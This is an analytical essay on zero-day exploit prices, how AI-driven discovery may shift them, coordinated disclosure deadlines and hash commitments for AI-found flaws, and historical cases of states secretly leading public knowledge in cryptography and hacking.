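Buyers pay for secrecy through exclusive sales, in which the seller promises not to sell the exploit to anyone else. This leaves defenders fewer chances to catch someone using it. The compilation *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) includes prices for both exclusive and non-exclusive sales from records of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team that leaked in 2015. The company bought non-exclusive exploits for Flash, then a common browser add-on, for $45,000 in 2013, $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. It paid $95,000 for exclusive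 rights to a Windows exploit after the seller had asked for $150,000.

Buyers and sellers both take risks. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they buy it, and that the longer it stays on the market, the more likely it is to lose its value. Paying in instalments splits some of this risk. Hacking Team paid half the price of the 2013 Flash exploit upfront and the rest in two monthly payments. Under such terms, a buyer can stop paying if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Some contracts also pay the seller to keep the exploit working after updates, so Ellis describes what governments buy as "maintained access".

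The price depends heavily on who is buying. The researcher Charlie Miller reported in 2007 that one US agency had offered him $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

### Posted prices since 2015

Zerodium, a US broker, published the first public price chart for exploits in November 2015. The most useful price to follow is for a full takeover of an up-to-date phone without any action by its owner, because this requires a chain of exploits against one of the best-defended consumer products. The table also includes bug bounties from Apple and Google.

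| Date | Buyer | Top posted price | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) | iPhone, remote takeover |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | iPhone, remote takeover |
| August 2017 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | iPhone, no user action |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | iPhone, no user action |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | iPhone or Android, full chain |
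| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | iPhone or Android, full chain |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | iPhone, no user action |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million | Any smartphone, by text message |
| October 2025 | Apple (bounty) | $2 million | iPhone, chain comparable to commercial spyware |
| Spring 2026 | Google (bounty) | $1.5 million | Pixel phone, no user action, survives a restart |

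The same headline price can cover different kinds of exploit. In August 2017 Zerodium kept its top price at $1.5 million but restricted it to attacks that needed no user action. IBTimes UK's *Hackers offered up to $500,000 for WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram zero-day exploits* reports that an attack requiring some action would now earn $1 million, so the offer for the easier kind had fallen by a third.

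The best comparison is between two offers for an iPhone takeover without user action. Zerodium offered $1.5 million in August 2017, and Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered about $6 million in 2024, a rise of roughly 23% a year. Crowdfense offered up to $9 million for chains that worked through text messages, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. These offers came well before models became good at building exploits, so any effect of AI has to be measured against prices that were already rising.

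TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, from Trend Micro's business division, found that Crowdfense's 2024 price list was still in place in April 2026. If the earlier trend had continued, the price of an iPhone exploit would have been about $9 million by then. The unchanged price may mean that the market had cooled, or only that nobody had updated the web page.

An iPhone exploit chain priced at $5–7 million would use up at least half of the $10 million budget that RAND assigns to a standard state operation, and would cost far more than the $1 million it assigns to a criminal syndicate. Crowdfense offered only $100,000 for an exploit against Cisco or Fortinet equipment, which many companies use to guard the edge of their networks. If AI made phone exploits that cheap, many more groups could afford them, provided a broker would sell to them.

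The two $20 million offers are less reliable evidence of what exploits sell for. One came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker, and the other from Advanced Security Solutions, then a new company in the Emirates. A broker can advertise a very high maximum to attract sellers and publicity, and it pays nothing unless someone delivers exactly what it asked for.

Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million, and bonuses can take it above $5 million. But a researcher who accepts a bounty reports the flaw to Apple and gives up the secrecy that makes an exploit valuable to a spy. TrendAI compared offers from the exploit broker Crowdfense with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organisers also report the flaws to the makers. Crowdfense offered about 20 to 40 times as much for a phone takeover, but only two to five times as much for an attack on a home router.

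### What buyers actually pay

The Peter Williams case gives a rare look at real exploit contracts. Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to Western governments and is owned by the US defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* gives some of the contract terms from court documents.

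| Item | Agreed price | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, 2022 | $240,000 | More to follow once the buyer confirmed that it worked, and for updates |
| Item 2, 2023 | $2 million | Includes later payments |
| Item 8, 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |

Williams agreed to the price of Item 2 two months after Operation Zero advertised its $20 million maximum. His price was far lower, but that doesn't show that Operation Zero pays less than it advertises for the same kind of exploit, because prosecutors never said what the items attacked. Item 2 may not have been a phone takeover, and Operation Zero offered as little as $200,000 for some mobile exploits in the same advertisement.

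The compilation of historical prices divides the $1.3 million that Williams received by eight and compares the result, about $162,000 per exploit, with the $20 million offer. This understates the real prices. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* values the contracts at up to $4 million in total, or about $500,000 per exploit, and Williams's arrangement with the broker ended when the FBI caught him. The exploits were also stolen, which may have weakened his bargaining position. He told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million, presumably to Trenchant, which could sell them legally to several governments.

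Other evidence suggests that buyers sometimes pay more than the posted prices. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017), a set of notes on a RAND study, quotes a research firm whose prices were three to five times Zerodium's. Zerodium's list gave what it would pay researchers, so part of the difference may be between wholesale and retail prices. Posted prices can therefore be too high or too low, and a 30% change in one would be well within the error.

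Prices actually paid are more reliable but become public too late to give early warning. The public learned of the Williams case in October 2025, three and a half years after his first sale. Hacking Team's payments became public because someone broke into the company. Such disclosures are irregular, so analysts can't count on a comparable figure the following year.

### Why a price change is ambiguous

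AI can lower exploit prices by increasing supply. If ten sellers can each offer an equally good exploit, a buyer has little reason to pay any of them the old price. But building exploits faster doesn't necessarily lower prices. RAND's study found that developers typically needed only about 22 days to build an exploit once they had a suitable flaw, and that labour accounted for little of the price compared with scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer.

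AI can also lower prices by shortening the time an exploit works. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to find and fix flaws in the Chrome browser and to deliver updates faster. An exploit may then stop working even if no other attacker has found the same flaw. D'Antoine calls a zero-day in heavily AI-scanned code a "half-day", because buyers have to assume it won't last long.

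Better defences push prices up. When a phone maker adds a layer of protection, a seller may need another exploit for the chain, and fewer people can build the full chain. In *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (January 2019), Schneier took Zerodium's increases as a sign of both growing demand and harder targets. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that broker prices rise despite better tools because the market reprices whatever is still scarce. AISLE sells AI security tools and benefits if customers believe that finding flaws remains difficult, but the argument is reasonable. If defenders use AI to remove the easy flaws, the remaining ones could cost more even while attackers' AI improves.

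RAND's figures make it possible to estimate the effect of shorter lives. The study, published in 2017, covered more than 200 zero-days from a private research group. Their average life was 6.9 years, measured from the first private discovery to public disclosure, according to Defense Daily. Suppose a buyer values access through one of these flaws at $10,000 a month, and the exploit works for as long as the flaw stays secret. The price a buyer would pay is then:

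- 6.9 years, or 82.8 months, at $10,000 a month: $828,000
- 2 years, or 24 months, at $10,000 a month: $240,000

If software makers rediscover flaws faster and this cuts the average life of an exploit from 6.9 years to two, the price falls by about 71%. Attackers are worse off, because the exploits they already own will stop working sooner. But someone who saw only the price might conclude that AI had made exploits abundant.

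Now suppose the average life stays at 6.9 years, but competition between AI-equipped sellers lowers the price to the same $240,000. A buyer with a fixed budget can afford nearly three and a half times as many exploits as before, and each lasts as long as it used to. The threat to hardened targets has therefore grown, even though the price change is the same as in the previous example.

The 71% figure applies if buyers value access in six years as much as access today. If they value each year 20% less than the year before, the fall is only about 54%. A buyer who needs one week of access to one phone might not care about the change.

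RAND's average is also a poor guide to how long a phone takeover keeps working, because a takeover that relies on a chain of flaws fails when any one of them is fixed. If a chain needs three flaws, each with an average life of 6.9 years and a constant, independent risk of discovery, it lasts 2.3 years on average. The owner can sometimes replace a fixed flaw, but this also costs money. Added defences can therefore make a chain more expensive to build, which raises its price, and shorten its life, which lowers its price.

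Expectations can also move prices. D'Antoine asks what would happen if some customers believed they had a shortcut to producing all the exploits they needed. An agency that believed this might stop buying. Its decision would be a useful signal if it had tested its own AI and knew that it worked, but the same fall in demand would not be new evidence if the agency had only read alarming headlines. Business problems can also be mistaken for a change in capability. SecurityWeek reported in March 2025 that Zerodium appeared to have closed, and ForkLog attributes its decline to richer competitors and faster updates by Apple and Google.

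### Prices since April 2026

There is little evidence from the period that matters most. No broker appears to have published a new price for a phone takeover since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. D'Antoine wrote in August that this part of the market could quickly become oversupplied or undersupplied, but gave no prices.

Criminal forums provide more recent data, though little about price trends. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day advertisements from January to October. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress, the website software, for 15%, mostly through add-ons by other developers. Some deals closed in less than six hours. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the advertisements that the exploit worked on current versions,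 and the researchers didn't confirm what the exploits could do.

Bounties have changed much more. In spring 2026 Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and cut its payments for routine Android and Chrome flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google was prioritizing the kinds of Android flaw that AI tools have more trouble finding. This is the most suggestive price change of the year, because we would expect it if AI had made simple flaws plentiful while the hardest exploit chains remained scarce.

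But Google sets these rewards to influence what researchers work on, and it also has to pay people to read the reports. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy* (2026) mentions a surge in submissions, many of them poor or describing flaws that can't be exploited. A company that receives a hundred false reports for every real flaw may cut its rewards even if real flaws are as rare as ever. In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty programme into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

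Google partly reversed the Chrome cuts in October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it quadrupled the base reward for memory flaws to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact ones. A week earlier, *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source programme, again because of automated submissions. Much of this change probably reflects Google's attempts to manage the number of reports it receives, since simple flaws surely didn't become plentiful in May and scarce again by October.

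The cost of producing exploits has fallen much more clearly than their price. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of whether AI models could find one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that was not in their training data. No generally available model could find it in May. One found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost had fallen to $4. The test covered only one flaw, which the testers already knew was there, and these figures leave out the cost of building an exploit. Xint also sells AI tools that find flaws.

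A full Chrome exploit chain is closer to what brokers buy. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that XBOW, the company whose system topped HackerOne's US ranking, used a public model to build one from three flaws in six days. In the headline, the chain is valued at $250,000, the same as Google's maximum reward for a full Chrome exploit. Crowdfense offered $1.5 million for a desktop chain. If small teams can regularly build these chains in a week, neither price is likely to last, unless Google fixes the flaws faster than the teams can find them.

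The clearest mismatch is in Linux. Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, while OpenAI's automated system produced 948 such exploits for about $1,279 each. Buying them all at Crowdfense's price would cost almost $95 million, more than three times its $30 million programme. No broker would do that, so $100,000 can't be the price of Linux exploits in large numbers. A lower Linux price on Crowdfense's next list would be fairly good evidence that AI-made exploits had reached the market, particularly if the phone prices stayed the same.

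### Which patterns would be informative?

Price changes are much easier to interpret alongside measurements of how long exploits last.

| Price | Exploit life | Most likely explanation | Evidence that attackers have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | More supply, or buyers making their own | Strong |
| Falls | Shorter | Faster rediscovery and patching | Weak |
| Rises | Steady | Better defences or more demand | Weak evidence against |
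| Rises | Shorter | Replacements are scarce and wear out quickly | Weak evidence against |

In the first case, an analyst would still have to rule out a fall in demand, for example because sanctions had driven away buyers. The United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, so a lower Russian price this year would be hard to interpret. Falling prices at several unconnected brokers would be better evidence. The product also has to stay the same, including the software version, whether the exploit needs user action and whether the sale is exclusive.

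A large stockpile of zero-days can quickly reveal a change in how long they last, even though many last for years. If flaws face a constant risk of discovery and last 6.9 years on average, about 13% of a stockpile should become public in a year. With an average life of two years, the figure is 39%. An owner of 100 zero-days would therefore expect to lose 13 in the first case and 39 in the second, and could probably tell the two cases apart within a year. The constant-risk assumption is roughly consistent with RAND's data. Under it, a quarter of flaws would last less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6, while SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) gives RAND's figures as 1.5 and 9.5.

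Only brokers, agencies and a few research firms have such exploit stockpiles. They could let an outside researcher publish the share of exploits they lose each year without naming any flaw, much as the research group behind RAND's 2017 study shared its data. Until someone repeats that study, the nearest public substitute is the rate at which independent researchers find the same flaw. RAND's study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, calls this the collision rate and found it to be low. This year, however, several Pwn2Own contestants appear to have found the same Firefox flaw. One contest can't establish a rate, but it suggests that at least some exploits now stay usable for less time, which would make falling prices weaker evidence of attackers' progress.

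Changes in contract terms could also be informative. If buyers expected exploits to stop working sooner, they would probably want to pay less at first and more in later instalments. A price cut without that change would suggest greater supply. Bounty programmes could help by publishing how many valid flaws they paid for at each reward level, as well as the total paid. TechRadar reports that Google paid researchers $17.1 million in 2025, but a total can rise because of more flaws, larger rewards or a few exceptional finds. A sharp increase in the number of complete exploit chains for phones, with the same reward and rules, would be much better evidence that the supply of top-quality exploits had grown.

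## How long do disclosure rules delay the evidence?

Researchers who report a flaw to the software's maker usually say when the details will become public, so this part of the lag is easier to measure than the secrecy around an exploit sold by a broker, which lasts as long as the exploit's owner can manage. Under Google's and Anthropic's current rules, full details should normally be public within about four and a half months of the report. OpenAI sets no limit, and no company's rules cover the time before someone reports a flaw.

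### From report to publication

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to publish a flaw without handing it to attackers. For the image viewer that misuses its memory when a picture contains too much data, it would go like this:

1. Report: the finder privately sends the maker a description of the flaw, often with a picture that triggers it.
2. Embargo: both sides keep the flaw secret while the maker works on it.
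3. Fix: the maker releases a corrected version.
4. User updates: people install that version over the following days or weeks. Attackers can now compare the old code with the new, so the secret is already leaking.
5. Publication: the finder releases the technical details.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, has the best-known disclosure deadlines. Its *90+30 policy* gives a software maker 90 days to release a fix and then gives users 30 days to install it. If the maker releases a fix on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes them anyway. A maker that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 more days, and the details then come out on day 120.

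Anthropic also currently allows 90 days. In November, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 onward. According to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company's reasoning is that the 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for a long time because other researchers were unlikely to find it, and that AI has made this assumption much less safe.

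| Finder | Time to fix | Wait after the fix | Longest normal wait for full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days | 135 days |
| Anthropic from 2027, high and critical flaws | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Anthropic from 2027, other flaws | 45 days | 30 days | 75 days |
| OpenAI | No deadline | No set period | No limit |

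Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 extra days for maintainers who are making progress, and Anthropic may allow more for an unusually complex fix or a flaw that affects many projects. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic and Project Zero aim for a fix within seven days.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI normally publishes only if the software's maker agrees, with exceptions for cases such as when attackers are using the flaw or the maker doesn't respond. This approach may be "developer-friendly", as OpenAI calls it, but unless an exception applies, a maker who would rather not discuss a flaw can delay the evidence indefinitely.

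Makers often finish well before the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 resolved reports from 2026 in early November, with a median time of 42 days. Adding the 30-day wait gives a typical lag of about ten weeks. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because another 44 reports were still open and six were overdue. (Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.)

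That page comes from a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now names the product, its maker and the disclosure deadline, but gives no technical details. Google's AI agent Big Sleep is also part of the trial. Outsiders can therefore count Big Sleep's reports within about a week, but they must wait for the details to judge how hard the flaws were to find.

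### Proving a finding without revealing it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic could describe only a few of them, so it published cryptographic hashes for some of the rest.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string or to write a different document that gives the same one. A finder can therefore publish the string immediately and the document after the fix is released. Anyone can then run the function on the document and check that the result matches the published string.

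Carlini and colleagues published hashes of 15 documents this way. The documents included two browser exploit chains, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and three reports on flaws in cryptography libraries. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. It also claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws, but the April post contained nothing about those that readers could check later.

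A hash is very weak evidence until the finder releases the document. Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that the files "could be empty". Once the document is released, the hash proves that the finder had it when the hash was published, but not that an AI found the flaw without help.

A finder could also cheat by publishing a thousand hashes and releasing only the hundred documents that turned out well. Anthropic now keeps a much longer list of hashes, and *About this dashboard* (2026) describes two rules that make such cheating harder. Hashes stay on the list even if Anthropic withdraws the finding, and each document records Claude's original severity rating, so the company can't quietly lower an exaggerated rating later.

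The dates are less reliable, because the "date committed" on the list comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. The date of the earliest public copy of the hash is better evidence of when a model had a capability.

Hashes also depend on the finder keeping its promise to publish. In June, VulnCheck noticed ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline but were still secret. In November, Anthropic gave the maintainers of overdue high and critical flaws another 30 days, and said it would start publishing the unfixed ones on 1 January 2027. A flaw that was overdue in June could therefore stay secret for nine months or more after it was reported. It is reasonable to give overworked volunteers more time, but moving the deadline makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the finder was telling the truth.

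### Mythos Preview: 42 days, then months

According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since previous event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February | – | – |
| Announcement, with details of a few fixed flaws | 7 April | 42 | 42 |
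| First dashboard figures | 22 May | 45 | 87 |
| Promised limit for details of flaws reported by 7 April | 20 August | 90 | 177 |

The public therefore learned of the model six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. Six weeks is a minimum for the delay, since the model must have had much of its ability before anyone started using it. Some outsiders knew sooner. Anthropic said in April that many Glasswing partners had already used the model for several weeks and that the company had been discussing the model's hacking ability with US officials.

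Anthropic promised to meet the last date in the table, but the overdue findings suggest that it did not always do so. Some details would have been out of date even if they were published on schedule. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so by 20 August readers could have been studying exploits from a model that Mythos 5 had replaced ten weeks earlier.

### GPT-6 Astra: 116 days from warning to outside results

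OpenAI gave a warning much sooner, publishing *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since previous event | Days since warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI warns that Astra might be Critical | 7 August | – | – |
| OpenAI reports that much Astra work is paused | 18 August | 11 | 11 |
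| OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 1 September | 14 | 25 |
| AISI publishes its Zero Energy results | 1 December | 91 | 116 |

The 116 days exclude any time staff spent using Astra before the warning, so they aren't comparable with the 177 days for Mythos Preview.

The rating may have slowed some of the testing. In its August update, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. That is sensible, but it means that evidence may take longer to collect for models that look more dangerous.

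Zero Energy is a simulation, so its weaknesses don't put any maker's customers at risk, and AISI could publish as soon as it had built the range, run the tests and written them up. An embargo therefore can't explain the 91 days between the rating and AISI's results. But Astra also found zero-days in real products. In September, OpenAI was still reporting two of them to the maintainers, and its policy sets no date for making such flaws public, so the most direct evidence about Astra could come out last or never.

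Testers can avoid embargoes by using simulations or old flaws. Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe Mythos Preview's best exploits, so they explained two it had built for Linux flaws fixed more than a year earlier. Readers got the full details immediately, but the model's training data might have included information about those flaws.

### Delays that no deadline covers

The 90-day period starts when a flaw is reported, not when it is found. Someone has to check each finding before it is reported, and Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with projects before sending them many reports. It says on its dashboard that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report.

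In the 164 days between the dashboard's May and November figures, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while the number of known fixes grew by about three a day. At that pace, Anthropic would need more than four years to report the remaining 33,000 or so candidates. The wait could be shorter, because many of them will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms and Anthropic could hire more reviewers. Even so, the queue probably delays a typical finding longer than the embargo does.

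Shorter disclosure deadlines might bring some evidence forward by two months, but they don't shorten the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the reported flaws by November. If they can't work faster, shorter deadlines will make more flaws public before a fix exists, and attackers will read the details too.

Restricted access also holds back evidence, because independent researchers can't test a model they can't use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and initially said it would share their findings itself. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that this suggested the partners couldn't publish on their own. Anthropic changed the rule in May to let them share their findings publicly. According to Quartz (2026), US congressman Josh Gottheimer encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to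 take a similar approach.

Governments can restrict access too. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the United States used export controls to recall Mythos 5 worldwide three days after its release to vetted defenders. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, roughly two and a half weeks after imposing them. That delay is short for this subject, but the government warned that it could bring the controls back.

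The delay is harder to estimate for government tests. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on Astra. AISI publishes much of what it finds, but an intelligence agency that learned a model could break into its rivals' systems would have good reason to keep that secret, and no disclosure policy would require it to publish. Some of the most informative test results may therefore never be made public.

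### Reasons to publish early, or to exaggerate

Companies also have reasons to publish their results quickly. If several researchers use AI to find the same flaw, the company that waits may lose the credit, as happened when AISLE reported an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did. Frightening results attract customers and press coverage. ITPro notes that some people saw Anthropic's caution over Mythos as at least partly marketing.

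Investors are another audience, and a company about to sell shares benefits if they think its models are unusually powerful. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, three days after it announced the shorter deadlines. This timing is weak evidence of exaggeration, though, because Anthropic had made its main claims about Mythos Preview seven months earlier and was publishing about security almost every month.

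Outside researchers also want attention. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws and shared them with *Newsweek* days after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The flaws were in software built around a standard Anthropic introduced, and the researchers did not report breaking into Anthropic's own systems. Makers had released fixes for the five flaws Alt Security identified publicly. Many of the others were still awaiting fixes, so readers had little way to judge them.

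Publishing totals quickly can also unintentionally inflate them. Three of the totals on Anthropic's dashboard fell from October to November, mainly because the company discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates of each other. Anthropic explained the change openly, but people who had quoted the October totals had used figures that were too high.

### Telling embargoed substance from promotion

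During an embargo, testers have good reason to withhold a product's name and how its flaw works, but little reason to withhold how many products they tried, how often the model failed, what the attempts cost, which defences were on or what the people involved did. Those facts would rarely help an attacker, and readers need them to judge how strong the result is as evidence about hardened targets.

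Anthropic's April post only partly met this standard. It gave the number of runs and the cost for OpenBSD, and reported that the model had failed to exploit the Linux kernel over a network. It gave neither the number of attempts nor the cost for the browser exploits. OpenAI disclosed how long Astra's expert tests took and what help the model had, and it published Irregular's unfavourable finding about fully hardened targets, but it didn't say how many products its experts had tried.

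Confirmation from the software's maker is stronger evidence than any of this. A maker who ships a fix and credits the finder has examined the flaw, and usually has no reason to flatter an AI company. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox were therefore good evidence, even though Mozilla was a Glasswing partner.

An announcement should barely change anyone's estimate if it has no outside confirmation, reports no failures, and gives no hashes or date for releasing the details, since a company with a much weaker model could have published the same thing. Hashes and a date at least give readers something to check. Anthropic's next release date is 1 January 2027. Its claims about flaws that are still secret will deserve more trust if the overdue findings appear then, match their hashes and turn out to be as serious as Claude originally rated them, and less if the date slips again.

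## How far ahead of public knowledge have states been?

Disclosure deadlines apply only to people who intend to publish. A state agency that finds a flaw or a new method of attack can keep it secret for decades. RAND assumes that top agencies do this, since its definition of OC5 includes expertise "years ahead" of what is public. A few old secrets have come out and give some idea of how large the gap has been.

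### Five known leads

The table gives two intervals for each case, both starting when a state first had a method. The lead ends when the public had an equivalent method. The period of secrecy ends when the public learned that the state had the method. The two can be very different because the public can develop an equivalent without knowing that a state already has one.

| Case | State had it by | Lead over the public | Kept secret for | Main advantage |
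|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption at GCHQ | 1973 | 4 years, to 1977 | 24 years, to 1997 | Idea |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 16 years, to 1990 | 20 years, to 1994 | Idea |
| Collision attack in the Flame malware | Early 2010 | None for the result; about 2 years for the exact method | About 2 years, to 2012 | Idea, in part |
| The Equation Group's hard-drive implant | About 2008 | About 5 years, to 2013 | About 5 years, to 2013 | Organisation |
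| EternalBlue | 2012 or earlier | At least 5 years, to 2017 | At least 5 years, to 2017 | Secret flaw |

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, using a key that anyone may see. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman introduced the best-known version, RSA, in 1977. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, had devised essentially the same system in 1973, building on an idea of his colleague James Ellis. GCHQ kept the discovery secret for 24 years but seems to have made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

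Differential cryptanalysis recovers a secret key by tracking how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990 and found that DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s, resisted it unusually well. IBM had designed DES with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. Neither had explained certain tables of numbers in it, and critics suspected that the tables hid a weakness. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed that IBM had known of the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The NSA already knew of the technique too, and IBM had kept it secret after discussions with the agency.

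Flame was a spying program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It posed as a Windows update using a forged Microsoft certificate. Its makers forged the certificate by producing two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an old hash function. Researchers had publicly forged a certificate in a similar way in 2008, but when the cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's certificate, he found a variant of the attack that nobody had published.

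The Equation Group is Kaspersky's name for a set of hackers whom most experts believe to be part of the NSA. One of the group's tools rewrote a hard drive's built-in software, so it survived even if the owner erased the disk. An NSA catalogue from about 2008, which leaked in December 2013, lists an implant of this kind. The NSA also reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, for more than five years before Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

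### Ideas, secret flaws and organisation

The public is unable to match a state only when the state is ahead in ideas. Before 1990, an outside team with unlimited money would still have had to invent differential cryptanalysis itself in order to use it. By contrast, any skilled researcher who looked hard enough at the right part of Windows could have found the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and the NSA was ahead because it had looked and kept the flaw secret.

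The Equation Group's hard-drive implant mostly required organisation. In 2013 Jeroen Domburg, a Dutch engineer, publicly showed that he could reprogram the chip inside a hard drive. The implant used the same idea on drives from about a dozen manufacturers, which took far more work. Stuxnet's makers also had an organisational lead, since they needed engineers and front companies as well as exploits.

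EternalBlue might not stay secret for five years today if Microsoft searched its own code with a model as good as Mythos Preview. A state's lead in ideas is harder for AI to close, because the model has to solve a research problem whose answer isn't in its training data.

The cases also support RAND's "years ahead" more strongly for cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, than for breaking into computers. Both times a state had ideas long before the public did, the ideas were in cryptography. The exposed tools for breaking into computers mostly show that the NSA knew of more flaws, and had more people and more patience, than anyone outside it.

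### Why the known cases can mislead

The table can include only leads that have been exposed. If an agency made a discovery in 2010 and keeps it secret for 24 years, as GCHQ once did with one of its own, outsiders can't count it until 2034. So every known lead that began in 2010 has lasted less than 17 years, whatever agencies are still hiding. This selection effect alone could explain why the table seems to show secrets coming out much sooner now than in the 1970s.

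How a secret is used also affects its chance of exposure. Flame, the hard-drive implant and EternalBlue left traces on victims' machines or existed as files that someone could leak. An agency that uses new mathematics to read messages it has already intercepted leaves nothing on anyone's computer. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last US codebreaking successes documented in detail date from World War II, although the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country.

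There is also a bias toward overstating states' lead, because people remember the striking cases. In the early 1990s, Mitsuru Matsui published another way to attack DES, called linear cryptanalysis. DES resists differential cryptanalysis better, which suggests that its designers didn't know about linear cryptanalysis. That would be a case where public research was ahead of the NSA, but such cases make poor stories and rarely get counted.

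The table shows that states have led the public in ideas by four years in one case and 16 in another. It can't show how long a lead usually is or how often agencies have one, and it includes no Russian or Chinese cases.

### Do states still lead now that companies build the best models?

In the 1970s the NSA could hire the best codebreakers and buy the best computers. Private companies now build the strongest AI models. An agency that wanted to train a better one in secret would need a huge number of chips, a lot of electricity and researchers whom those companies also want to hire.

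Private models have begun to produce new attacks on cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), considers the two results very different in quality. Both are still relevant here because they are new methods, and a lead in methods is the kind that matters most. Two results from the autumn are closer to work that states may already have done.

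### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA

RSA is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that the key's owner multiplied to make it. Longer numbers are harder to split, so most systems have replaced 1024-bit keys with keys of at least 2048 bits.

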